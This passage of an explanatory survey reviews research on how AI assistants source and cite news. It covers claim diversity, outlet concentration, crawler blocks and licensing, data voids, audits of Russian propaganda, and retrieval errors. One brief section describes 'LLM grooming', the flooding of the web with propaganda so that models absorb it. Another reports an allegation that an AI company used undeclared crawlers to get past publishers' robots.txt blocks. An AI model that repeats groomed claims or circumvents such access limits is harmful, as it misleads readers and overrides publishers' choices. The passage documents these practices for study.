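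No one appears to have repeated the study with these newer models. A repeat should include people answering the same questions under a time limit. The Stanford team could not arrange this, so it is unclear how well a journalist with a search engine would have done. A repeat should also include smaller outlets, because the BBC is prominent and well indexed, and the researchers expect that models might do worse on less prominent publications.

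The closest later work, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, is a British project with a different design. Fact-checkers asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. But models sometimes presented old information as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. These mistakes resemble the Stanford cases in which a model found the right subject but the wrong date or scope.

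## How narrow is the range of claims and outlets?

Language models make a smaller range of claims than the web pages an ordinary search returns, and AI assistants' news citations are concentrated on fewer outlets than readers' visits are. Both gaps are moderate. In the largest study of claims, search results were at least 18.7% more diverse than the best model. In the largest study of outlets, citations were 1.23 to 2.08 times as concentrated as readers' visits, depending on the assistant. Researchers measured claims with one index and outlets with another, and the two can give quite different scores for the same distribution.

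### One set of shares, two scores

Suppose an assistant takes 70% of its citations from one newspaper and 10% from each of three others. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is then:

70² + 10² + 10² + 10² = 5,200

Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of outlets, which is the number of equally cited outlets that would produce the same score. Here it is about 1.9.

For four claims with the same shares, Hill-Shannon diversity is:

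exp(−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1)) ≈ exp(0.94) ≈ 2.6

With four equal shares of 25%, the HHI is 2,500 and both methods give an effective number of 4.

The scores for unequal shares differ because squaring makes small shares count for very little. The big newspaper accounts for 94% of the 5,200 points, whereas the three rarer claims account for 73% of the entropy. The difference grows when there are many small shares. If thirty outlets with 1% each replace the three with 10%, the effective number from the HHI rises only from 1.9 to 2.0, but Hill-Shannon diversity doubles from 2.6 to 5.1. The HHI is therefore a good measure of dominance, and competition regulators use it to assess mergers. Hill-Shannon diversity is better for claims, because a reader may need a rare one.

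### Counting claims

In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025, since revised), Wright, Masud and colleagues measured the diversity of claims made by 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families. The 155 topics included general subjects such as democracy, as well as people and historical events from 12 countries. Each model answered 200 prompts per topic, such as a request for an essay, once using only what it learned in training and once with retrieved web pages, for a total of 1.7 million answers.

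A language model then split the answers, three sentences at a time, into 70 million individual claims, or about 41 per answer. Software put two claims in the same group only if each implied the other. Similar wording was not enough, because two claims can differ by one word and contradict each other.

Wright and colleagues estimated each sample's coverage, which is the chance that the model's next claim would belong to a group already in the sample. As in Turing's method for unseen facts, the estimate depends mainly on how many claims occur only once, and it falls as that number rises. They removed claims at random until all the models' samples had the same coverage, and then calculated Hill-Shannon diversity. Comparing equal numbers of claims would have understated the diversity of the more varied models, because their samples would have missed more rare claims.

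The diversity of claims has risen over time in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5 made more than five times as many effective claims per topic as GPT-4o. Retrieval raised the average from about 940 effective claims to about 1,600. Large models made about 400 fewer effective claims than small ones. The researchers suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat the same material.

No model produced as wide a range of claims as ordinary search. The top 40 Google results for each topic contained 3,110 effective claims on average, 18.7% more than the 2,621 from GPT-5, the best model. The true gap is at least this large because the search sample generally had lower coverage than the models' samples, so more of its rare claims were missing.

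Retrieval helped more with countries whose search results were themselves more diverse (a correlation of 0.73). The researchers had searched from the United States. Without retrieval, the models' claims about five of eight countries matched English Wikipedia significantly more than Wikipedia in the local language. For the other three, neither version matched significantly more. The Stanford test found a similar shift from Hindi to English sources.

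These figures describe what a large group of users might see between them. A single answer contains about 41 claims, not 2,621. The topics were well documented and predated every model's training cutoff, so the study covers background knowledge rather than breaking news. GPT-5 was the newest model tested, and diversity had been rising quickly, so later models may have closed the gap.

Two features of the method could distort the comparison. The software left out about 14% of the stray claims that belonged in an existing group, which inflates diversity. If websites phrase the same fact in more ways than a single model does, this error would exaggerate search's lead. The index also ignores whether claims are true, so a model that invents a different date in every answer scores as more diverse. Hallucination may therefore account for part of the small models' advantage.

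A coarser test found almost no gap between Google and AI search systems. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) put about 4,700 queries to Google and five AI search systems, listed the broad concepts that came up for each query, and checked how many each system mentioned. The AI systems covered 71–78% on average, and Google's first ten results covered 78%. Unlike Wright and colleagues, they compared single answers with the titles and short previews of search results, not with full pages. An answer can also mention every main aspect of a subject and still omit most of the specific claims people make about it.

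Ordinary search did cover more concepts on the queries where the systems agreed least, which were often vague or ambiguous. It covered 67%, compared with 55% for Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. It also showed more disagreement. On yes-or-no questions, all ten search results took the same position only 16% of the time, while the AI systems gave a plain yes or no 74% of the time. A plain answer is convenient when the question is settled, but it may leave readers unaware that a policy is disputed.

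### The same few answers

A model can keep giving the same answer even when it could produce many other valid ones. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, to write about a well-known member of each of six professions. When asked for a short article about a physicist, Llama 4 chose Stephen Hawking all 100 times. Together, the ten models named only 70 physicists, about 6% of the 1,077 on Wikipedia's list. When asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes, models repeatedly gave Euclid's proof, although mathematicians have published about 200 others.

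The 6% figure exaggerates the problem, since many physicists on Wikipedia's list are not well known. Repetition is better evidence of a narrow range. In ten separate attempts at the same prompt, a model named 2.9 different valid people on average. When the user kept asking for a different person in one conversation, ten replies produced 8.2. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choice is, hardly helped. Gemini 3 changed the wording of its story about a chemist but still chose Antoine Lavoisier.

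Much of the narrowness therefore comes from models' default answers, and users can reduce it by asking for alternatives. Asking for too many, however, can produce invalid answers. When the researchers told models to avoid every name they had already given, 71% of the names from Qwen 2.5, a small model, were invalid, including Aristotle as a woman philosopher.

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar do not think models should always maximise variety. A standard example is fine for someone who wants the name of one physicist. It becomes a problem when people want to compare or explore, or when thousands of users separately get the same one. Their prompts were not about news, but a reporter who asks a model to suggest an expert or a precedent is making a similar request.

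### Could the range keep shrinking?

Andrew Peterson coined the term "knowledge collapse" for the fear that AI will progressively narrow the information available to people. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) connects this fear to research on agenda-setting, which finds that a subject's prominence influences public attitudes and politics. If most people relied on a few similar models, the subjects those models left out could disappear from public debate even though documents about them still existed.

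In a related problem called model collapse, models get worse when developers train them repeatedly on AI-generated text. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether having several different models slows this down. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models, pooled what the models wrote, and trained them on the pool for ten rounds. The single model was best at predicting real Wikipedia text over the first few rounds, but the group of four did best over all ten. The models had about 125 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of current assistants, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't show how fast it would work in practice.

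The loop can also run through human writers. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article themselves. AI-text detectors would not flag the article, but the film choices are still the model's, and a later search may feed them back to a model.

So far the evidence does not show a collapse in the range of claims. Wright and colleagues found the range widening in models' own output, although they warn that AI text could erase the benefit of retrieval if it came to dominate search results. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), which reviews a related economic model, concludes that the danger of collapse is real but conditional. It depends partly on how much less effort people put into producing knowledge once AI can answer for them, which the economic study did not measure.

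### Who gets the citations

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) has the most extensive data on outlets. The researchers compiled the owners of 9,761 news sites from Wikipedia and Wikidata and added estimates of each site's traffic. The marketing company Ahrefs supplied counts of how often five AI systems cited each site when answering questions from Google's "People Also Ask" boxes. For each country, Carragher and Carley divided the HHI of citations by the HHI of traffic to the same sites. A ratio above 1 means the AI system's citations are concentrated on fewer outlets than readers' visits are.

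| System | Median ratio by outlet | Median ratio by owner | Countries with a ratio above 1, by outlet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 | 65 of 76 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 | 59 of 76 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 | 60 of 76 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 | 61 of 76 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 | 51 of 76 |

In the 42 countries with the best ownership data, the median HHI of traffic by owner was 1,715, equivalent to about 5.8 owners of equal size. In a country with that score, Gemini's ratio would reduce that number to about 3.3 and Grok's to about 5.3.

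The systems also tend to favour the same outlets. Their rankings of outlets correlated with each other at 0.65. If they shared only a preference for popular outlets, the figure should be about 0.26 (0.51 × 0.51), because the typical correlation between a system's ranking and the ranking by traffic was 0.51. The outlet that AI cited most was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries.

Something other than popularity must link the systems, but it could be the questions they were asked rather than a shared preference for certain publishers. Ahrefs drew its questions for every system from the same source. If many of those questions concern health or consumer products, outlets that specialise in those subjects will rank highly on every system.

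Traffic is also a debatable standard, because people visit news sites out of habit, for sports coverage or to read a columnist, whereas an assistant looks for pages that answer a question. Comparing the outlets that assistants cite with those in ordinary search results would show more directly what AI has changed. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) cites earlier audits which found that ordinary search also concentrates on a few popular outlets.

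Yang analysed 366,087 citations in people's conversations with 12 AI search models from March to May 2025. Only 9% went to news outlets. The table shows how unevenly each company's models distributed them.

| Provider | Share of news citations going to the top 20 outlets | Number of news outlets cited | Gini index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 67.3% | 707 | 0.83 |
| Google | 31.9% | 881 | 0.69 |
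| Perplexity | 28.5% | 1,430 | 0.77 |

The Gini index runs from 0, when every outlet gets the same number of citations, to 1, when a single outlet gets nearly all of them. By this measure, Perplexity's citations are spread less equally than Google's, even though its top 20 outlets take a smaller share, because Perplexity cited hundreds of outlets only once or twice. These rarely cited outlets raise the index, but they also give readers more variety.

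Reuters received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations and the Associated Press 12.2%. The published shares give OpenAI an HHI of roughly 800, or about 12 effective outlets. Google's and Perplexity's HHIs must be below 125, which means at least 80 effective outlets each. These figures pool questions from many countries, so they are not comparable with Carragher and Carley's national figures.

OpenAI was by far the most concentrated provider in Yang's data, but ChatGPT came second to last in the later study and Gemini came first. The two studies used different questions and methods of comparison. Companies also change their models, search tools and licensing deals, so a ranking of assistants by breadth may not last long.

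Carragher and Carley estimate that ownership concentration in the US news business would rise by 33.3% if all visits from search went through Google's AI Overviews and followed their citations. By the same measure, Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026, which brought CBS News and CNN under one owner, raised concentration by 9.9%. But the researchers have no evidence yet that traffic follows citations, and they cite an estimate that people click only about one AI citation in twenty, so outlets could lose visits without any rival gaining them.

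### State-controlled media

When people asked questions in their country's national language, AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic. Carragher and Carley found this by combining data from 16 countries in Search Arena, the collection of conversations that Yang also used.

State-controlled outlets got almost exactly the share of citations that their traffic implied (1.01 times), while the matched commercial outlets got only 0.61 times theirs. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 1.65, so the ratio is high almost entirely because the systems cited the commercial outlets less than their traffic implied.

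Russia and China account for 58% of the 2,961 citations. In China, state-controlled outlets got 1.37 times the citations their traffic predicted, and commercial outlets got 0.59 times. In Russia, the figures were 0.78 and 0.64. When the researchers weighted each country equally, the results were too uncertain to show a preference for state media. The Ahrefs data, which come mostly from questions in English, showed no such preference either.

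The language of the question seems to matter more. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of citations to a country's own media when people asked in the national language, and 6.0% when they asked in English. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a dataset of 118 million state-media articles, reports that giving models articles that states publish for foreign audiences made the models' answers in different languages diverge further. Two people who ask about the same war, one in Russian and one in English, may therefore get different accounts as well as different links.

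### Short answers, partial data and unreliable additions

A short answer has room to cite only a few news outlets. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the paper behind the Stanford test, models averaged between 1.3 and 4.0 links per answer. Carragher and Carley accept that this limit may make some extra concentration unavoidable. If an assistant uses only the top few results, an outlet that usually ranks slightly above its rivals can receive nearly all the citations.

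But the small number of links per answer can't fully explain the narrow range of outlets, because a hundred answers with one link each could cite a hundred different outlets. Many AI systems also cite as many sources as a page of search results. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, counted an average of 9.7 sources per query for Gemini, 9.2 for AI Overviews and 8.8 for ordinary Google results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited the most sources per answer of four assistants, 14.7, yet drew on the most concentrated set of websites.

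Incomplete data are a more serious weakness. Ahrefs does not publish its questions, which lean towards English and the United States. English-language outlets make up 27% of the news sites in its data and get 40% of the traffic but 62% of the citations. Only 1,653 of the 4,584 cited outlets have a known owner. In Britain, the ownership data include 54% of the corporate titles listed in a separate directory but 9% of the independent titles. Leaving out small independent outlets makes a market look more concentrated than it is.

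Several checks suggest that the main finding is sound and that citations are probably more concentrated than traffic. When Carragher and Carley looked only at English-language outlets, citations were more concentrated than traffic in 14 of 16 countries. In the Search Arena data, citations by outlet were 1.60 to 1.76 times as concentrated as traffic, though Gemini's result there was not statistically significant. The exact ratios for individual assistants and countries are much less certain than the overall finding.

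Using a wider range of websites may not help if the added sites are unreliable or major news organisations are still missing. Grossman and colleagues found that the thousand most visited websites supplied 28% of Gemini's sources, compared with 38% for ordinary search. For queries about American politicians, however, 15.0% of Gemini's rated sources had questionable credibility, compared with 10.6% for ordinary search. Gemini also never cited 21 popular publishers, including Reuters and the BBC, that block it through a Google crawler setting.

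Yang's results show the same trade-off. OpenAI's models had the narrowest range of outlets but the highest share of high-quality ones, at 96.2%, compared with 89.7% for Perplexity. A reader checking an earthquake's magnitude loses little if every answer cites Reuters, but a regional paper or a union's statement may contain information about a local hospital's closure that no international agency has reported.

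Users give companies little reason to improve their sources. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, Yang found that people tended to prefer the longer answer. Neither the quality nor the political leaning of the cited outlets significantly affected which answer they preferred.

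## What narrows the sources, and how does that cause errors?

An AI assistant can only use pages that its search tool finds and that publishers let it read, and it reads few of those. This is often harmless, but it causes errors when the pages all copy one mistaken report or when only propagandists have written about a subject. Researchers have documented both problems but disagree about how common they are. Published estimates of how often assistants repeat Russian propaganda range from 5% to about 70%, largely because the auditors asked different questions and counted different things.

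### Search ranking and the number of pages read

Search engines rank pages by how well they match the query and by signs of prominence, such as links from other sites. An assistant that opens only the top results therefore selects its sources by the same criteria. Assistants also start from different lists of results because they use different search engines. A memo by the American think tank FDD (2026) reports that Claude searches with Brave and Gemini with Google's index, while OpenAI has used a mix of Bing and Google.

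In *Synthetic Sources?*, Mowafak Allaham and Nicholas Diakopoulos counted the pages that four assistants cited when answering 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Gemini cited the fewest, averaging 7.3 per answer, and answers about politics had fewer citations than those on the other two topics. Twenty-five websites, led by Wikipedia, supplied 24% of all citations, and few of them were news outlets. Most of the thousands of other sites appeared only once or twice. Small sites can therefore be cited, but an answer cites only about eight pages, so it is partly luck whether one comes from the only site with the relevant local fact.

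### Crawler blocks and licensing deals

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools in October and November 2025. IPPR's *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* (2026) gives the share of answers that cited each outlet. Tobitt's *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (2026) adds each outlet's share of the links to news sites.

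| Tool | Answers citing the BBC | Most-cited news outlet | That outlet's share of news links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google AI Overviews | 52.5% | BBC | 41% |
| Gemini | 0% | The Guardian | 37% |
| Perplexity | 36% | BBC | 31% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | The Guardian | 27% |

The BBC was the top news source in Google's AI Overviews but absent from Google's Gemini, most likely because Google gave publishers different controls over the two. At the time, a publisher could withdraw from Gemini without affecting its place in Google Search, but withdrawing from AI Overviews meant losing visibility there. In January 2026, the British competition regulator said publishers should be able to leave AI Overviews while staying in Search, and Google replied that it was exploring the idea.

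A block works only if the AI company respects it. The BBC blocks Perplexity's crawlers with robots.txt, a file listing which pages crawlers may fetch, but Perplexity still cited the BBC more than any other news outlet. The internet company Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around such blocks. Perplexity said that it respects robots.txt but works with outside crawling firms, and that it had changed its agreements with them. OpenAI says it respects the BBC's choice to stay out of ChatGPT, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*.

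The evidence on licensing is weaker. The Guardian has a deal with OpenAI and appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, while the Telegraph appeared in 4% and the Daily Mail in none. But the Guardian had an even larger share of Gemini's news links, which a deal with OpenAI can't explain. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to compare an outlet's citations before and after it signed a deal. If deals do make outlets more prominent, local papers will lose most, because they are the least likely to get a deal. In *The future of news*, a UK House of Lords committee raised the same concern about smaller outlets.

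IPPR's test was small and used queries written by an AI model. The think tank also campaigns for AI companies to pay publishers, and it acknowledges that the sources a tool cites can change overnight. The contrast between Google's two products is large enough to be credible despite these limitations, but the exact percentages are of little use a year later.

Blocking AI crawlers may also lower the average quality of the sources that remain. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research in which reputable news sites blocked these crawlers more often than misinformation sites did. FDD argues that assistants often send readers to state media because it is free, while prominent Western outlets are behind paywalls.

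A Canadian audit suggests that readers often get the facts anyway. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) found that AI models covered the content of 64% of paywalled stories and 70% of free ones, since other outlets had usually reported the same news. In such cases, a paywall or block deprives the publisher of a link but has little effect on what the reader learns. With an exclusive story, AI models have no other outlet's report to draw on.

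### Five links, one report

Suppose a coach crash injures 13 people. A news agency mishears the number and reports 30. A national newspaper and a broadcaster print the agency's text, a regional paper rewrites it, a web portal republishes the newspaper's version, and an automated site paraphrases the portal. An AI assistant then writes that 30 people were injured and cites all five. Each page exists and supports the sentence, so the answer passes a citation check.

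If a reporter gets a figure like this wrong one time in twenty, the chance that five reporters working independently would all get it wrong is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. Here only one reporter asked a source, so the chance of error is still one in twenty. The five citations have an HHI of 2,000 by outlet but 10,000 by origin.

Now suppose a local paper phones the hospital and prints the correct figure. An assistant that goes with the majority finds five pages with the wrong figure and one with the correct one, so it repeats the error. If it grouped the pages by origin, it would count one source for each figure and could report that accounts differ. But grouping them requires knowing which pages copied which, and the evidence for that is easily lost. The automated site may drop the agency's name, or the assistant may credit the newspaper for the agency's work, which is one of the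 errors in the BBC/EBU toolkit.

Professionals run into this problem too. In *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (Yu, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a media worker in China said that a source from an AI tool could look useful but turn out to be an obscure outlet reposting somebody else's material.

### When the right page is missing

Yu and colleagues also tested what happens when an assistant misses the one source that has the answer. CORRECTIV, a German investigative newsroom, had reported that a factory's groundwater permit runs until 2042 and allows 1.3 million cubic metres a year. On 31 October 2026 the researchers asked three assistants for both figures. GPT-6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 replied that they could not find them. Gemini 3 answered 2040 and 450,000 cubic metres, about a third of the true volume. All three answered correctly when given the link,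 so they could read the page but had failed to find or choose it.

Assistants can also use a general source in place of a specific one. A study of the 2023 heatwaves in northern China estimated 1,036 excess deaths in its main analysis and 1,308 in a supplementary table. When asked for the supplementary figure, all three assistants described the main findings and left that figure out. When given the link, only GPT-6 found it. A reporter in a hurry could easily mistake the main figure for the supplementary one.

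Sometimes no reliable page exists. Researchers use the term "data void" for a subject that credible sources hardly cover, and whoever does publish on it supplies the answer. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), gives an example. Russia's defence ministry announced that its forces had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says never happened. Mainstream outlets did not report the claim, so there was no rebuttal to find. Asked whether Russia had taken Volnoye, Mistral Large answered "Yes" without a caveat. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to the ministry, and added that it had found reports only in Russian state media and no independent confirmation.

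Mistral was also inconsistent. GDI asked the question eight times, and the answers ranged from stating the capture as fact to saying there was no evidence for it.

In GDI's small test, excluding a list of 191 bad sites cut the number of answers for which those sites appeared in Claude's search results from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 without the list and 13 with it. Perhaps unlisted pages carried the same claims.

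Breaking news, like a data void, can leave an assistant with few sources. In the first hour after an event, one official statement may be the only account online, so an assistant that searches then has nothing to compare it with.

### AI-generated pages among the citations

Some of the pages that assistants cite are written by AI. Allaham and Diakopoulos downloaded the text of 19,154 cited pages and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Pangram classified about 16% of the pages as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

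The true share is probably higher. Pangram made no mistakes on the researchers' own set of 200 human and 200 AI texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, the real figure would be about 23%. This estimate is rough because some of the 105 articles may have had human authors. The researchers also couldn't download 27% of the cited pages, many of which were PDFs, videos or images.

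Of the AI-generated pages, 97% came from outside the 25 most-cited websites. This complicates the case for wider sourcing, because an assistant that uses more of the less-cited sites will also pick up more machine-written text. One site, factually.co, calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and supplied 28 of the AI-generated pages. An assistant that cites it is using one AI system's answer as evidence for another's.

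The audit measured how many pages AI had written but did not check how many were wrong. Some of the AI-written pages were on reputable sites, including a US government archive of medical research. The danger for news is that AI can easily turn one mistaken agency report into dozens of differently worded articles, which look more independent than reprints do.

### Why audits of Russian propaganda disagree

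The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that publish pro-Russian material in many languages. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites produce no original content and instead republish state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. They published 3.6 million articles in 2024. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia contributors had used the network's pages as references. This gives its claims the standing of Wikipedia, which AI assistants cite heavily.

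Some researchers think the network's text is aimed mainly at AI models rather than human readers. They call this tactic LLM grooming, which means flooding the web with text so that models absorb it in training or find it in searches. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers removed the network's sites from its training text because of this concern.

The best-known estimate comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten assistants repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. The assistants debunked the claim in 48% of answers and gave no real response in 18%, according to the AI Incident Database. About six weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on four assistants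 for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and found that 5% of answers repeated false claims.

Other audits covered Russian sources more broadly. ISD's *Talking Points* looked for any content that researchers attribute to the Russian state. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) describes how the British think tank Demos studied claims from one sanctioned outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The largest test, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), used software to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models.

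| Audit | Questions | What counted | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false claims spread by Pravda | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts on Pravda claims, some obscure | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | The same | Linking to a Pravda site | 8% |
| ISD | 300 queries in five languages | Including Russian state-attributed content | 18% |
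| Demos, in InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | Supporting or amplifying the claim | About 17% |
| GDI | Claims in data voids | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 70–71% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives | Agreeing with the narrative | Under 10% |

The choice of questions matters most. GDI chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, where an assistant is least likely to find a rebuttal. When Greene and Shapiro asked ordinary questions about Ukraine, the rate fell below their headline figure. Wording also matters. In ISD's test, almost a quarter of answers to questions designed to elicit pro-Russian views included Kremlin-attributed sources, compared with just over 10% for neutral questions.

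The share of questions that concern data voids can greatly change an audit's result. Suppose an assistant repeats a false claim in 70% of answers about data voids and 2% of all others. Two auditors could both measure this assistant correctly, yet one would find an overall rate of 36% if half of their questions concerned data voids, and the other would find 5.4% if one in twenty did.

Definitions account for much of the rest. GDI's 70% includes answers such as Claude's on Volnoye, which a careful reader would probably find useful. When Claude repeated a claim, it presented it as true in 28% of answers; for Mistral, the figure was 48%. That is about 20% of all answers about contested claims for Claude and 34% for Mistral.

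The gap between NewsGuard's 33% and the 5% from Alyukov and colleagues is harder to explain, because five of the 13 prompts Alyukov and colleagues used came from NewsGuard's report. Those five produced 160 of the 416 answers, so even if they accounted for all 21 answers that supported a false claim, their rate would be only 13%. NewsGuard tested six more assistants, and some may have done much worse. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or its marking rules, and that it counted some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. Without the full prompts and rules, outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed to the gap.

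Greene and Shapiro blame the earlier high estimates mainly on a lack of scale. That can't be the full reason, since a small sample makes an estimate less precise but doesn't push it upwards. Their complaint about "opaquely selected questions" is more convincing, because an auditor who picks questions that assistants are likely to fail will get a high failure rate however many answers they collect.

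The cause is also disputed. Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain their results better than grooming does. Of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda sites, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from prompts that closely matched obscure Pravda stories. None came from the three prompts about widely debunked claims. If the network had reshaped the models' general knowledge, its links should have appeared more evenly across the prompts. The evidence is thin, with only 13 prompts and one day of testing. A propagandist could also target data voids on purpose. The distinction matters little to someone reading the answer, but it affects the remedy. Filtering training text would help against grooming, while filling a data void requires someone to publish an accurate account.

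For most questions about the war, then, the risk of getting Kremlin claims from a leading assistant appears low. The risk is much higher for a specific claim that no reliable outlet has examined, and reporters often have to check such claims.

### What reporters' own tools leave out

Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 media professionals, ten in Germany, four in China and two in Malaysia, about how they use AI. They argue that the tools set a "source horizon", a limit on which sources a reporter can consider. To appear in an article, a source must exist, the system must be able to retrieve it, the answer must include it, and the reporter must choose to use it. An editor reading the finished article sees only the sources that met all four conditions.

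Several interviewees had run into this limit. One, researching a foundation in the Middle East, could not get an AI tool to find anything in Arabic. The tool also missed material on WeChat, where many Chinese companies and news outlets publish exclusively. When the same journalist researched a subject they had covered before, the tool returned only their own earlier articles. Another interviewee found that models' answers tended to support whatever approach the user started with.

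Most interviewees treated such gaps as faults of accuracy or skill, and responded by checking originals, rewriting the prompt or doing the work themselves. They worried about a narrow range of views when discussing personalised news for readers, but rarely when discussing their own research. Yu and colleagues think this matters because the usual fixes only work on what the tool has returned. For example, checking every fact in an AI summary won't reveal a union statement the tool never found. One interviewee, however, said that journalists already fall back on the same familiar experts and that AI can suggest others.

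Besides the source-finding tasks on the groundwater permit and the heatwave deaths, the study includes a second small test, in which models rewrote 12 news articles for five kinds of reader. Every rewrite kept the article's main idea, but on average the rewrites kept only about 75% of the details the researchers had marked as essential. Telling the models to preserve the meaning raised this by about five percentage points. Versions for different readers also lost different details. About a third of the essential details in Gemini's versions for language learners and specialists appeared in only one of the two.

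Interviews can show how people work and how they explain their problems, but they can't establish how often a tool hides a relevant source, because nobody can report a source they never saw. Yu and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and chose people for variety, so the share who held a given view is weak evidence about journalists in general. The source-finding test had only four tasks, which the researchers picked to illustrate ways information goes missing. It shows that current assistants can miss a public investigation, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

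The study also did not compare AI assistants with ordinary search. A reporter using Google might have missed the CORRECTIV article too, and might have found fewer sources overall. Settling that would require an experiment in which some reporters research a story with an assistant and others use a search engine. A subject expert would then list the sources each group missed.

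## How much does retrieving sources help?

Retrieval prevents invented references better than it prevents factual errors. In a test on scientific questions, 78–98% of the papers that models cited from memory did not exist, while a system that searched a library of papers invented none. Commercial legal research tools that use retrieval still hallucinated on 17–33% of questions. Models need retrieval to answer questions about current events. Without it, models in the Stanford news test lost 31 to 46 percentage points of accuracy.

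Retrieval can reduce false statements, give more statements a supporting source, or widen the range of sources. It can do one of these without the others. For example, a system may find twice as many sources without supporting its statements any better.

### From a question to an answer

In the maternity ward example, suppose a reader asks an assistant, in English, why the ward is closing. A good answer would include the health authority's explanation, the union's objection and the budget documents published in the region's other language.

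The model writes one or more search queries, and a search engine returns titles, web addresses and short previews. Software opens some of the pages, splits them into passages, ranks the passages and puts the top few into the prompt. The model then writes its answer.

| Step | What can go wrong | In the maternity ward question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forming queries | The query is vague or assumes an answer | The model searches for "maternity ward midwife shortage", so every result is about staffing |
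| Searching | The engine misses a page, or the site blocks access to it | The English query does not bring up the paper with the budget documents |
| Ranking | Similar wording counts for more than relevance | An article about another hospital's ward ranks above the union's statement |
| Choosing passages | Copies fill the available places | Reprints of the authority's press release take three places out of five |
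| Writing | The model ignores a disagreement or links unrelated facts | The answer blames a falling birth rate, which one article mentioned only as background |

Retrieval systems often rank passages in two steps. The first turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and keeps the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A slower model then processes the question together with each remaining passage and scores the pair. Superficial resemblance can mislead the first step. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked the legal research tool Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered a real case decided by another judge, probably because the plaintiff's name was Luther.

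Many systems repeat these steps, so they also have to decide when to stop. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, had GPT-5 label the mistakes that two smaller models made in search tasks. On one set of 100 questions, GPT-5-mini stopped too early 75 times and MiroThinker-30B only once. On a harder set, poor search queries were the most common problem for both models, affecting 41 and 47 questions out of 100.

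Failed steps matter less if the model keeps trying. In one set of tasks, 72% of MiroThinker's steps contained an error, usually choosing the wrong tool, yet it answered 63% of the questions correctly.

### STORM: more questions before writing

The simplest retrieval systems search once for the topic and write from the results. STORM, a Stanford University system for drafting encyclopedia-style articles, does much more research. Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, designed it to look up Wikipedia articles on related subjects and use their tables of contents to choose five perspectives, plus a sixth for basic facts. For an Olympic opening ceremony, one perspective might be that of an event planner who asks about transport and budgets.

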